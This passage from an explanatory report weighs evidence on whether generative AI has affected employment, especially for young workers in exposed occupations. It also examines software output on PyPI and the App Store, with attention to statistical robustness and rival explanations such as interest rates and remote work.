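Massenkoff and McCrory published their method in March 2026, "before meaningful effects have emerged", hoping this would make later findings more credible than explanations made up afterwards. They named unemployment as their main outcome because it measures harm most directly. An unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one, whereas a fall in job adverts could be offset by new openings in a related occupation.

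One study compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude data, such as cooks and lifeguards. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was not significant. The study estimated that its method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6% would therefore be clearly visible.

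Naming one main outcome gives researchers less room to choose which result to report, but the exposure score can still change. Massenkoff and McCrory plan to update the score with new usage data. In Yin and Ogut's tests, changing only the Claude data to a newer version nearly doubled the estimated effect on employment. To keep the method fixed, Anthropic would also need to report results based on the original scores in each update.

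Unemployment also reveals sudden job losses better than gradual ones, because most people leave unemployment within a few months. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, modelled steady losses since ChatGPT's release. In their model, only about 2.8% of the workers displaced so far would be unemployed at the end of a typical month. For average unemployment in the exposed group to rise by 1 percentage point, cumulative losses would have to average about 36% of its jobs (1 ÷ 0.028). The model exaggerates the problem by assuming that nobody who leaves unemployment returns to it, but slow displacement could clearly be large before it noticeably raised unemployment.

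The only sign of an effect was in a different outcome, the rate at which people start new jobs. Among people aged 22 to 25, that rate was 14% lower in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory call this "just barely statistically significant" and found no such fall among older workers. Their priority was unemployment, so a result this close to the cutoff in a second outcome and one age group could easily be a false positive. But they had a reason to look there, because a Stanford study of payroll records had already reported falling employment in that age group. TechInformed reports that Anthropic later corrected the chart of this result, which had swapped the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups.

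### Small rises in unemployment

Kaymak found in November 2026 that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations. Several of the estimates described as null are also small and positive, so much of the apparent disagreement between them and Kaymak's finding is about which estimates pass the significance cutoff. Dominski and colleagues found a rise of 0.16 points per standard deviation of exposure, which was not significant. Meng and Chen re-estimated Anthropic's comparison and found a rise of 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.58. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a rise of about 0.2 points using the GPT-4 score. These figures are not on exactly the same scale.

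Their similarity is weak evidence that AI had an effect, because studies that use the same household survey share its sampling error. Such a rise may also mean little. In a placebo test, Meng and Chen applied the Anthropic comparison to the period from November 2015 to January 2019 and found a rise of 0.31 points, larger than the one since ChatGPT's release.

### What the null results rule out

Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss the null results on employment can rule out. They compared the data with an extreme case in which firms turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. For their main calculation, they re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations using the Current Population Survey for early 2022 to early 2026.

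1. In surveys since late 2024, US workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. Over the dates in this comparison, each hour of use saved about 0.36 hours.
2. If firms cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, employment would therefore fall by 0.36% for each 1% of work time that involves AI. This is the benchmark of 0.36.
3. Employment in exposed occupations rose by 1.3% relative to the others, with a 95% interval from −5.0% to +7.6%. The largest fall compatible with the data is 5.0%.
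4. Meng and Chen assume that AI time is proportional to the exposure score. Their figures then imply that exposed occupations do about 13 percentage points more of their work with AI than the others do.
5. Dividing the largest compatible fall by that difference gives 5.0 ÷ 12.8, or 0.39, which is the upper bound.

The bound of 0.39 is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the data cannot rule out that firms turned every saved hour into job cuts. That would lower employment in exposed occupations by about 4.6% (0.36 × 12.8), and the interval extends to a fall of 5.0%. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the test would detect a 4.6% fall only about 30% of the time. If nothing else was raising employment in exposed occupations, the interval does rule out much larger losses, such as a relative fall of 10%.

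A similar comparison based on work by Bharat Chandar gave a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. Meng and Chen also tried official employment estimates for 686 occupations. Excluding the benchmark with those estimates would require a standard error 51 to 64% smaller, and therefore roughly four to eight times as much independent information.

One control made a large difference in Meng and Chen's comparison of 686 occupations. When they compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as computer jobs with other computer jobs, employment fell by a non-significant 0.7% per standard deviation of exposure. Without that restriction, it fell by a clearly significant 2.7%. But the unrestricted comparison also showed a 1.6% fall for 2016 to 2019, with an interval that only just included zero. An analyst could present the 2.7% fall as an effect of AI, although much of it may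 continue an older trend.

### Choices made after seeing the results

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and Meng and Chen list choices they made after seeing relevant results, including which occupations had enough data to include, how to match job codes across years, and which weights to use. An earlier version of the analysis, which removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, did exclude the benchmark. But it estimated the confidence interval from 499 resampled datasets, so each end of a 95% interval depended on only about 12 of them. With 1,996,000 resampled datasets, the bound became 0.38 and the interval no longer excluded the benchmark.

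The conclusion holds in all eight specifications, with bounds from 0.37 to 0.56, each above its benchmark. But all eight assume that AI time is proportional to exposure, and the available data give that assumption little support. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI time rose with exposure only 23% as steeply as the assumption requires, with an interval from −9% to 56%.

Those groups are too broad to show differences between individual occupations. If the same figure applied at that level, the share of work done with AI would be only about 3 percentage points higher in exposed occupations. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, relative employment in those occupations would fall by about 1%, and the test would detect a drop that small only about 6% of the time. Larger employment surveys alone would not solve this problem, so Meng and Chen recommend that trackers publish AI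 hours by occupation.

### Comparing workplaces by actual use

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compare Danish workers and workplaces by their actual use of AI rather than by exposure scores. Henseke and colleagues cite the pair's 2025 study as evidence that the rapid adoption of chatbots may not yet have had detectable effects on earnings or recorded hours. The pair's 2026 study compares workplaces that encourage staff to use AI with those that don't. According to Meng and Chen, it found that a decline in early-career employment was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, since job losses caused by firms' own use of AI should be concentrated in the firms that use it.

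The Danish results may also exclude more than the American ones. In Meng and Chen's calculation, encouragement raises the share of workers using AI by about 35 percentage points, and users save about 3% of their time, so workplaces that encourage AI use save roughly an extra 1% of working time. Early-career workers hold about 8% of jobs, and the data rule out a reduction of more than 0.33 points in that share at these workplaces. If only young workers lose jobs, a reduction of that size means losing about 0.36% of all jobs, or roughly a third of the time saved. The calculation assumes that workers who use AI because of encouragement save as much time as other users. It cannot detect losses that affect all ages equally, because it relies on young workers' share of jobs.

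Firms' choice of whether to encourage AI is another possible confounder. If growing firms are more likely to encourage it, their hiring could hide job losses that AI caused. Researchers could remove that bias by studying firms that encouraged AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a software supplier adding it to a product they already used.

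## The employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The best-known sign that AI may be reducing employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had held steady or grown among experienced workers in the same occupations. The three Stanford economists have since revised the study twice. Other researchers have attributed the gap to interest rates, remote work and a general slowdown in hiring. The study is therefore a useful example for distinguishing a chance finding from a real gap with another cause.

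### What the payroll records show

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. For the latest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's version of the Eloundou score and divided them into five groups.

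Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups therefore ended 19% below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, while every older age group at these firms grew, by as much as 11%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more of them left. The decline was widespread across occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but only about 30% of the most exposed, and dropping all computer occupations barely changes the main estimate.

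### Is the gap a product of chance?

The paper's two main regression tables contain 288 coefficients. They cover four exposure groups (each compared with the least exposed), six age groups, six sets of controls and two samples of firms. The main coefficient is a fall of 17.9 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6.

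That is a z-score of 5.0, and a Bonferroni correction for 288 tests requires about 3.8. The p-value is about 0.0000007, so the result would remain significant after a correction for about 75,000 tests. Even a long unreported search, such as one through the 19,440 combinations counted earlier, would be unlikely to produce it by chance.

The other coefficients fit this reading. Thirty-seven of the 288 are significant at the 5% level, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Nine pass the Bonferroni cutoff, and all nine are for ages 22 to 25.

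This calculation assumes that the standard errors are right. If the correct value of the main one is a third larger than reported, the result no longer passes the cutoff for 288 tests. To lose ordinary significance, the result would need a standard error two and a half times as large. The regression uses one before-and-after change per occupation, which avoids the problem that misled studies of the imaginary laws. The standard errors could still be too small if related occupations rise and fall together. They hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated about 90 families of occupations as the units of evidence, but those families are too narrow to capture a shock to all office work.

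*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) shows how much such broad shocks can matter. It uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government data on employment by industry and age, to compare the change for young workers in exposed industries with the corresponding change for older workers. The gap was 17.8 log points (roughly 16%) with a standard error of 4.6, which implies a p-value of about 0.0001.

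They then shuffled the exposure scores among industries. The p-value was 0.002 when any industry could receive any score, but 0.12 when they shuffled scores only within broad sectors. Shuffling within sectors keeps each sector's average exposure roughly the same, so much of the gap could come from differences between sectors such as finance and construction. AI could have caused those differences, but so could anything else that has affected a few sectors since 2022.

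### How the headline figure changed

The headline estimate of the employment gap was 13% in August 2025, 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026. The first two figures come from a regression that adjusts for changes at each firm, but the third is unadjusted, so the three don't form a series. The unadjusted gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 percentage points in the following year, rather than the 6 points between the first and last headline figures.

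The adjusted estimates compare young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs at the same firm in the same month, so a slump at one company cannot create a gap. They have become weaker for the most exposed occupations. The table shows, in log points, the change in employment at ages 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations.

| Version of the within-firm estimate | Most exposed fifth | Next fifth |
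|---|---|---|
| August 2025, original rules for including firms | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, original rules | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, looser rules | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Between the two versions, the Stanford team added 11 months of data, improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores, and filled in missing job titles. They report that the within-firm estimates are the most sensitive to the processing changes.

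The estimate in the second row is no longer significant, but the effect may still exist. The p-value implies an interval from about −15 to +4, which includes the original −11.7. But the pattern is odd for an effect of AI, because the most exposed occupations now show a smaller decline than the next group. Noise in the exposure scores could explain that, as could a cause other than AI.

The within-firm estimates are also much smaller than the unadjusted gap, so part of that gap probably reflects slower growth at firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs, although the samples and weights differ too much for an exact comparison. Whether to remove that part is debatable, because if AI allowed a call-centre company to shrink its whole workforce, a comparison within the company would miss the effect.

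Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the unadjusted gap because it requires no modelling choices. The gap can be calculated without a regression, but it still depends on the start month, the age band and the choice to compare the top two groups with the bottom three. They also changed the headline measure in the same revision in which the old one weakened. Nothing suggests that the weakening prompted the change, and they report the old measure in an appendix.

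The size of the gap also depends on the treatment of missing job titles, which affect about 30% of the workers. The main version fills in each missing title with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one recorded. With this method, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth is 12% below its November 2022 level. The drop is 8% without any filling and 7% when only earlier titles are used.

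The least exposed groups grow in all three versions, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which version is used. But filling in from later records can add more workers to 2022 than to mid-2026, because a new employee in June 2026 has no later record yet. That could exaggerate a decline, and it would widen the gap between groups if it affected exposed jobs more than others.

### What the controls change

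The next table shows how the main estimate changes when the regression controls for other features of occupations. The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the sample of firms present since 2018 as primary because it lets them examine earlier trends.

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
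| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Only controlling for education changes the estimate much, halving it in one sample and removing more than two thirds of it in the other. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt the job market for young graduates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI itself may affect graduates more than other workers, because language models are best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, as controlling for occupation may have removed part of the effect in Krueger's study of computer users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues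 treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range.

With the education control, the 95% interval runs from about −20 to +1. It is this wide because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves the regression few similar occupations to compare. The interval includes both zero and the original estimate, so the control does not show that education explains the gap.

Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, so education alone cannot explain the whole pattern. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with smaller differences by exposure, as one would expect if the market for graduates had weakened generally.

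### Payroll records and the census survey

A result that isn't due to chance may still not hold for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked theirs against the American Community Survey. In the survey, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The payroll records show a fall of 13.2 points over the same period, which is far outside that interval, so sampling error in the survey cannot explain the difference.

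The payroll records and the survey agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are −23 and −21 points respectively. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the payroll gap is −7 points and the survey shows a rise of 25 points for exposed jobs. The payroll sample has relatively few young workers in those fields and many in professional services.

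The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 survey. Without weights, the survey estimate moves from −2.2 to −4.7, which closes less than a quarter of the difference from the payroll estimate. Limiting the survey to full-time employees like those in the payroll data closes none of it.

Another possible reason is that the payroll sample includes only firms that stayed in it for the whole period. Employment at these firms grew 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls outside farming. If young people moved from exposed jobs at these firms to similar jobs elsewhere, such as at new companies, the payroll gap would overstate the national one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but very small firms are rare in both versions of their data. They advise against applying the 19% to the whole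 economy.

The monthly Current Population Survey samples too few young workers to establish the size of the gap in any single occupation. It includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and estimated employment in such groups often changes by 20% or more from one month to the next.

### The months after August 2025

Figures published after the first version can test its result because the analysis could not have been fitted to them. If a gap due to chance faded by 5% a month, as in the earlier example, a 15% shortfall in July 2025 would have shrunk to about 8.5% by June 2026. Instead, the shortfall grew to 19%.

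Some of that growth could come from the new processing if the 15% was calculated from the data as they stood in 2025. But the gap between the most and least exposed fifths also widened under a single method, from an average of 13.2 points in 2024 to 20.5 by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern, whatever it is, is not going away.

The within-firm estimate, the headline measure at the time, is less favourable because it did not grow for the most exposed fifth under the original rules, as the earlier table shows. Nobody had registered which measure would decide the test, so a supporter and a critic could each cite the one that supported their view.

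The Current Population Survey provides a separate check, with figures up to September 2026. Meng and Chen had written a dated plan that named two periods to examine, and added the standard errors later. They compared young workers in exposed occupations with other young workers, then subtracted the same difference among workers aged 30 to 49.

| Period, compared with January to October 2022 | Change in log points (standard error) |
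|---|---|
| November 2022 to June 2025 | −1.8 (4.0) |
| July 2025 to September 2026 | −12.7 (5.6) |

The interval in the first row runs from about −10 to +6, so it includes zero. It also includes the average gap implied by the payroll finding, since a gap that grew steadily from zero to 15% would average about half that over the period. The survey was therefore too small to contradict the payroll finding.

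The second row is significant, with a p-value of 0.02, and in the direction the payroll study implied, but the result is fragile. With two other exposure measures, the estimates are −7.6 and −7.3 and not significant, and the p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three measures. Giving each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight reduces the estimate to −2.0. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. The gap arose because employment grew among young workers in other jobs and among older workers in exposed jobs.

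More unseen data arrive each month as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures on its Canaries Dashboard (*AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). The months after June 2026 would be a cleaner test if the lab kept a copy of its June data-processing method and used it to report both the unadjusted gap and the within-firm estimate.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

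If AI caused the gap, it should have opened only after useful AI tools became common. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* examines this with monthly unemployment insurance records for 22 broad groups of occupations. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a lower risk of claiming benefits than others, but their risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off rather than rising faster.

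The same study follows graduates through their LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, graduates from 2021 and 2022 were already starting fewer highly exposed jobs than earlier cohorts had. They were also under-represented in highly paid jobs, which suggests a wider problem than AI exposure. In one analysis, graduates from 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their peers, reversing the pattern in earlier cohorts. The reversal disappeared when the researchers followed every cohort for the same length of time, so it came from the shorter records for recent graduates.

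These results do not directly contradict the payroll study. The payroll gap comes from reduced hiring of young people, whereas unemployment insurance claims cover people who have lost jobs, and recent graduates often cannot claim. Early 2022 was also an unusual starting point, because claims had just fallen to a low after the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that their series has a pre-trend. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers could work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. It was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and is now about 17 points below it. They argue that if the fall were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

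That argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the boom alone caused the earlier fall. The relative decline ran at about 5 points a year from mid-2020 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and at about the same rate afterwards. A cause that began in 2020 or 2021 and never stopped would fit the figures as well as a boom that ended just as AI's effect began.

A sudden change in November 2022 would be surprising even if AI were responsible, because firms took time to adopt the tools and the tools kept improving. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that the within-firm decline became significant only in 2024, and concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier declines. A start in 2024 is more plausible for AI than one in late 2022, but the later revision weakened the estimates that support it.

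### Interest rates and hiring

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, attribute the pattern to the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. They argue that employment in exposed jobs began to fall months before ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' summary in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The study of insurance claims also supports this explanation. Its regression shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappears when the researchers allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. However, interest rates and AI use both rose over much of the same period, so a regression has little information to separate their effects.

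The Stanford team replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for that sensitivity left their main estimate almost unchanged, at −17.8. This evidence is limited because the sensitivity scores are based on interest rate changes before 2020, mainly reflect industries that produce goods, and cover workers of all ages. If the scores poorly measure how the 2022 increases affected young office workers, controlling for them will leave most of the bias in place. Meng and Chen tried their own measure of sensitivity and concluded that it was too weak to rule interest rates in or out.

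The stronger reply is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. But a single lasting cut in hiring can widen such a gap for years, because the 22-to-25 group turns over gradually. Suppose an occupation hires only 22-year-olds, and firms cut this hiring by 20% at the end of 2022 and hold it at that level. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 is then 5% lower after one year, 10% lower after two and 20% lower after four.

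In jobs that people start at 18, most workers who turn 22 in the few years after the hiring cut were hired before it, so employment at ages 22 to 25 takes longer to fall. Because graduate jobs tend to have high AI exposure, the gap would therefore widen even if firms had cut hiring equally everywhere. The gap's increase to 19% by June 2026 does not rule out this explanation. Under this explanation, the gap should stop growing around 2027 and later shrink, whereas a growing effect of AI would keep widening it.

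A slow labour market is a plausible source of such a cut. In *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, the Economic Innovation Group doubts that AI is behind young people's difficulties and describes a "low hire, low fire" economy, in which firms neither recruit nor dismiss many people, so established employees tend to keep their jobs while newcomers struggle to find work. This would also explain why the gap appears only among the young, which a slump affecting all workers in exposed occupations would not.

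Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this mechanism. They also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and another among workers aged 18 to 21, who enter exposed and less exposed jobs at more similar ages. These results are evidence against a purely mechanical explanation, although the sample of 18-to-21-year-olds is smaller and its employment figures are more volatile.

### Remote work

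Remote work could also hurt young people, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) uses online career profiles and job postings to study the share of new hires who are junior. According to the Stanford team's summary of the paper, the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring mostly disappears once the analysis accounts for remote work.

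Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll data and got the opposite result. They measured how many percentage points the junior share of new hires had changed since 2019 for each standard deviation of AI exposure.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure, on its own | −0.43 | −0.48 | −1.06 |
| AI exposure, with remote work included | −0.59 | −0.64 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, with AI exposure included | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.59 |

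In these figures, the decline in junior hiring is associated with AI exposure and not with remote work. The 2018 column is a placebo test because generative AI could not have affected hiring then. The difference between 2018 and 2019 is statistically significant and about as large as that between 2022 and 2019, so junior hiring in exposed jobs can shift by half a point from one year to the next without generative AI. Using 2018 instead of 2019 as the base year reduces the decline to 2025 from 1.06 to 0.63 points, or from 1.52 to 0.93 points with remote work included.

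The two teams also differed in how they defined "junior", with Lambert and Schindler using the seniority of the role and the Stanford team using age. Because remote work and AI exposure overlap, the regression also has to rely on exceptions to separate their effects, such as bank tellers (exposed but not remote) and family therapists (remote but less exposed). Small differences between datasets can then shift the estimated effect from one cause to the other. In the employment regressions, by contrast, controlling for remote work makes little difference to the main estimate in either sample of firms.

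### Government records and past recessions

US government records support the direction of the payroll finding. According to Meng and Chen, a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker found that employment at ages 22 to 24 in exposed industries had fallen by 12.4% relative to other industries by mid-2025. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of this decline to monetary policy. The records cover far more employers than ADP's payroll data, so the gap is not limited to ADP's clients. However, they classify workers by industry rather than occupation, so they cannot show whether the decline was among programmers or receptionists, for example.

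The same records go back far enough for a placebo test, using dates before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen kept today's exposure scores and measured the gap between young and older workers around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. The figures are changes in log points from a year-long base period to about three years later, in 21 states with complete records.

| | 2001 and after | 2008–2009 and after | 2022 to end of 2025 |
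|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Gap between young and older workers | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

Both recessions produced a gap about as large as the recent one. A weak labour market can therefore produce a gap of this size among young workers in exposed industries without AI.

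The recent gap differs from ordinary drift. Meng and Chen also measured 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the recession itself, and 95% of the gaps were between −8.4 and +8.3 points. But those periods overlap heavily. At most five separate three-year periods fit into 16 years, so this comparison provides much less evidence than 30 independent tests would.

The recent episode also differs from past recessions in how older workers fared. In 2001 and 2008–2009, their employment in exposed industries fell along with that of young workers. Since 2022 it appears to have risen slightly, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. A rival explanation based on weak demand has to account for the drop in hiring of young people while older workers' employment held up. Both the "low hire, low fire" account and AI's replacement of junior tasks explain this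 pattern. Meng and Chen designed these historical comparisons after seeing their main results and label them exploratory.

### Evidence on how people use AI

The rival explanations would be easier to dismiss if the losses tracked actual use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with records of what people ask Claude to do. They separated use that automates a task from use that assists a person, and included both in one regression with total use.

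Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 9.8% for each standard deviation of automated use, with a standard error of 1.8. Assisting use had no significant effect in this age group. The link with automation weakens steadily with age and also appears in later releases of the Claude data. The team considers this its most direct evidence on the mechanism, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

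The result is highly significant, but occupations with more automated use may differ from the others in other ways. They also use Claude more overall, which makes it harder to separate the effect of automated use from that of overall use. Meng and Chen's version with the Current Population Survey points in the same direction but is imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends.

The decline is also steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19%. These states may also have more technology firms, more remote work or a larger pandemic boom, so the comparison helps only a little in distinguishing between the explanations.

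Comparisons between employers would be more informative, but the existing ones conflict. In US data on CVs and job postings, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that, starting in 2023, junior employment fell at firms that advertised generative AI roles relative to firms that did not. The Danish comparison described earlier found no such difference between workplaces. The American firms that chose to adopt AI may have been changing their hiring for other reasons. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* notes that junior employment in the American data had already flattened by mid-2022. The payroll records could provide a larger test, but ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, so the Stanford team cannot yet identify which firms adopted AI.

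## Software output and productivity figures as signs of AI

AI's effects could also show up in how much people produce. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, so if it makes them faster, they should produce more software. If AI makes many other workers faster too, output per hour should grow faster across the economy.

### New packages and updates on PyPI

Fans of AI coding tools were claiming to be 2, 10 or even 100 times as productive as before. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, looked for the extra software on PyPI, the main public registry for sharing packages of Python code. The number of new packages showed no clear change after ChatGPT's release. It mostly ranged between 5,000 and 15,000 a month, and floods of spam and malware caused the few spikes.

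Anyone can upload a trivial package, so Gallagher and Dimmendaal turned to updates of packages that people use. They took the 15,000 most downloaded packages in December 2025 and counted each one's updates in its first 12 months. The median rose from 6 for packages first published in 2014 to 13 for those first published after ChatGPT's release. However, it had already reached 10 for packages from 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that software for automating releases may explain the trend.

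A much larger jump appeared only among recent, popular packages about AI. These had a median of 21 to 26 updates in their first year, while popular packages on other topics stayed at about 10.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal reached this subgroup in four steps. They switched from new packages to updates, then divided the packages by publication year, by whether they were about AI, and by popularity. With publication years from 2014 to 2024, the three divisions make 11 × 2 × 2 = 44 groups. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the jump is large and appears in several years, and there are 423 AI packages from 2024 alone. But each division was a reasonable response to the previous result. If topic had made no difference, they might have tried company backing or package size instead, and a jump there would also have had a plausible explanation.

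An earlier version of the analysis, published nine days before, shows how much the size of the jump depends on method.

| | 3 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages studied | 1,500 most downloaded | 15,000 most downloaded |
| How updates were counted | Per calendar year, scaling up part-years | In the first 12 months after publication |
| Median updates a year for new AI packages, 2023 | About 55 | 20 |
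| Comparison | More than 5 times the rate of older packages | Almost twice the rate of other packages of the same age |

Scaling up part of a year to a full year can exaggerate the rate, since a new package may need several quick fixes. Gallagher and Dimmendaal found a similar pattern after leaving out packages active for only a month or two, so the scaling was probably not the main reason for the difference. Both versions show a jump for AI packages, but an analyst could have reported either "five times" or "twice".

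### Why AI packages might have more updates

Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that people who build AI tools may be the most skilled at using them, or that money and enthusiasm for AI may lead more people to work longer hours on these packages. They doubt that skill explains everything, because the jump was much smaller among less popular AI packages. That argument is not decisive, since the most skilled developers may also write the most popular packages. Packages on other topics outnumbered AI packages by more than six to one among those published in 2021, but by less than two to one among those published in 2024, which supports the money explanation.

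AI packages may also need more updates because the models they connect to change every few months. If so, the extra updates would not be a sign of faster programmers or more money.

The popularity split is also hard to interpret because Gallagher and Dimmendaal measured downloads in December 2025, after the updates they were counting, and frequent updates may attract downloads. This applies to packages on any topic, so it does not explain the whole gap.

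The overall result is good evidence that programmers in general had not become ten times as productive by early 2026. It is weak evidence against a gain of 20%, which could easily go unnoticed in a series that swings between 5,000 and 15,000. It also relies on an assumption, stated by Gallagher and Dimmendaal, that people make more software when it becomes cheaper to produce. Employers could instead employ fewer programmers to produce the same amount of software.

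In March 2026, the month they published, the number of new packages jumped past 25,000, nearly double the figure for March 2025. They noted this in an April update. A jump in a single month could be another flood of spam, but "no surge in new packages" was no longer a safe description of the data.

### A fresh test of the package result

A fresh test would use packages that played no part in the search. An analyst could register a plan to study npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript, and count the updates that packages published in 2027 receive in their first 12 months. RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, could provide a second check.

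The plan would have to define "about AI" in advance. Gallagher and Dimmendaal had the language model GPT-5.2 classify packages from their descriptions, and its labels matched their own for 93 of 100 packages. Almost any software may soon mention AI in its description, so the plan should specify the model, its instructions and how to classify packages that merely include an AI feature. It should also measure each package's popularity in its first month, before most of its updates.

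The hypothesis would be that popular AI packages receive at least 1.5 times as many updates as other popular packages. Meeting this threshold would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but it would not show that AI made programmers faster, because more funding for AI projects could produce the same pattern on every registry. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst could count updates per contributor, which should rise if programmers are faster but not if there are only more of them. As a placebo test, the analyst could also look at cryptocurrency packages during the 2017 boom. If these also had twice as many updates as other packages, a fashionable topic can produce the pattern without AI coding tools.

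### The surge in new apps

Counts of phone apps show a very different pattern. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of new apps per year on Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025. "Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary language and letting AI write the code.

| Period | New apps on the App Store | Change from a year earlier |
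|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nearly 600,000 | +30% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | Roughly double |

The half-year count comes from TweakTown (2026), and the growth rate for that period comes from TechSpot (2026). At this pace, the total for 2026 will exceed one million, breaking the 2016 record of 890,000.

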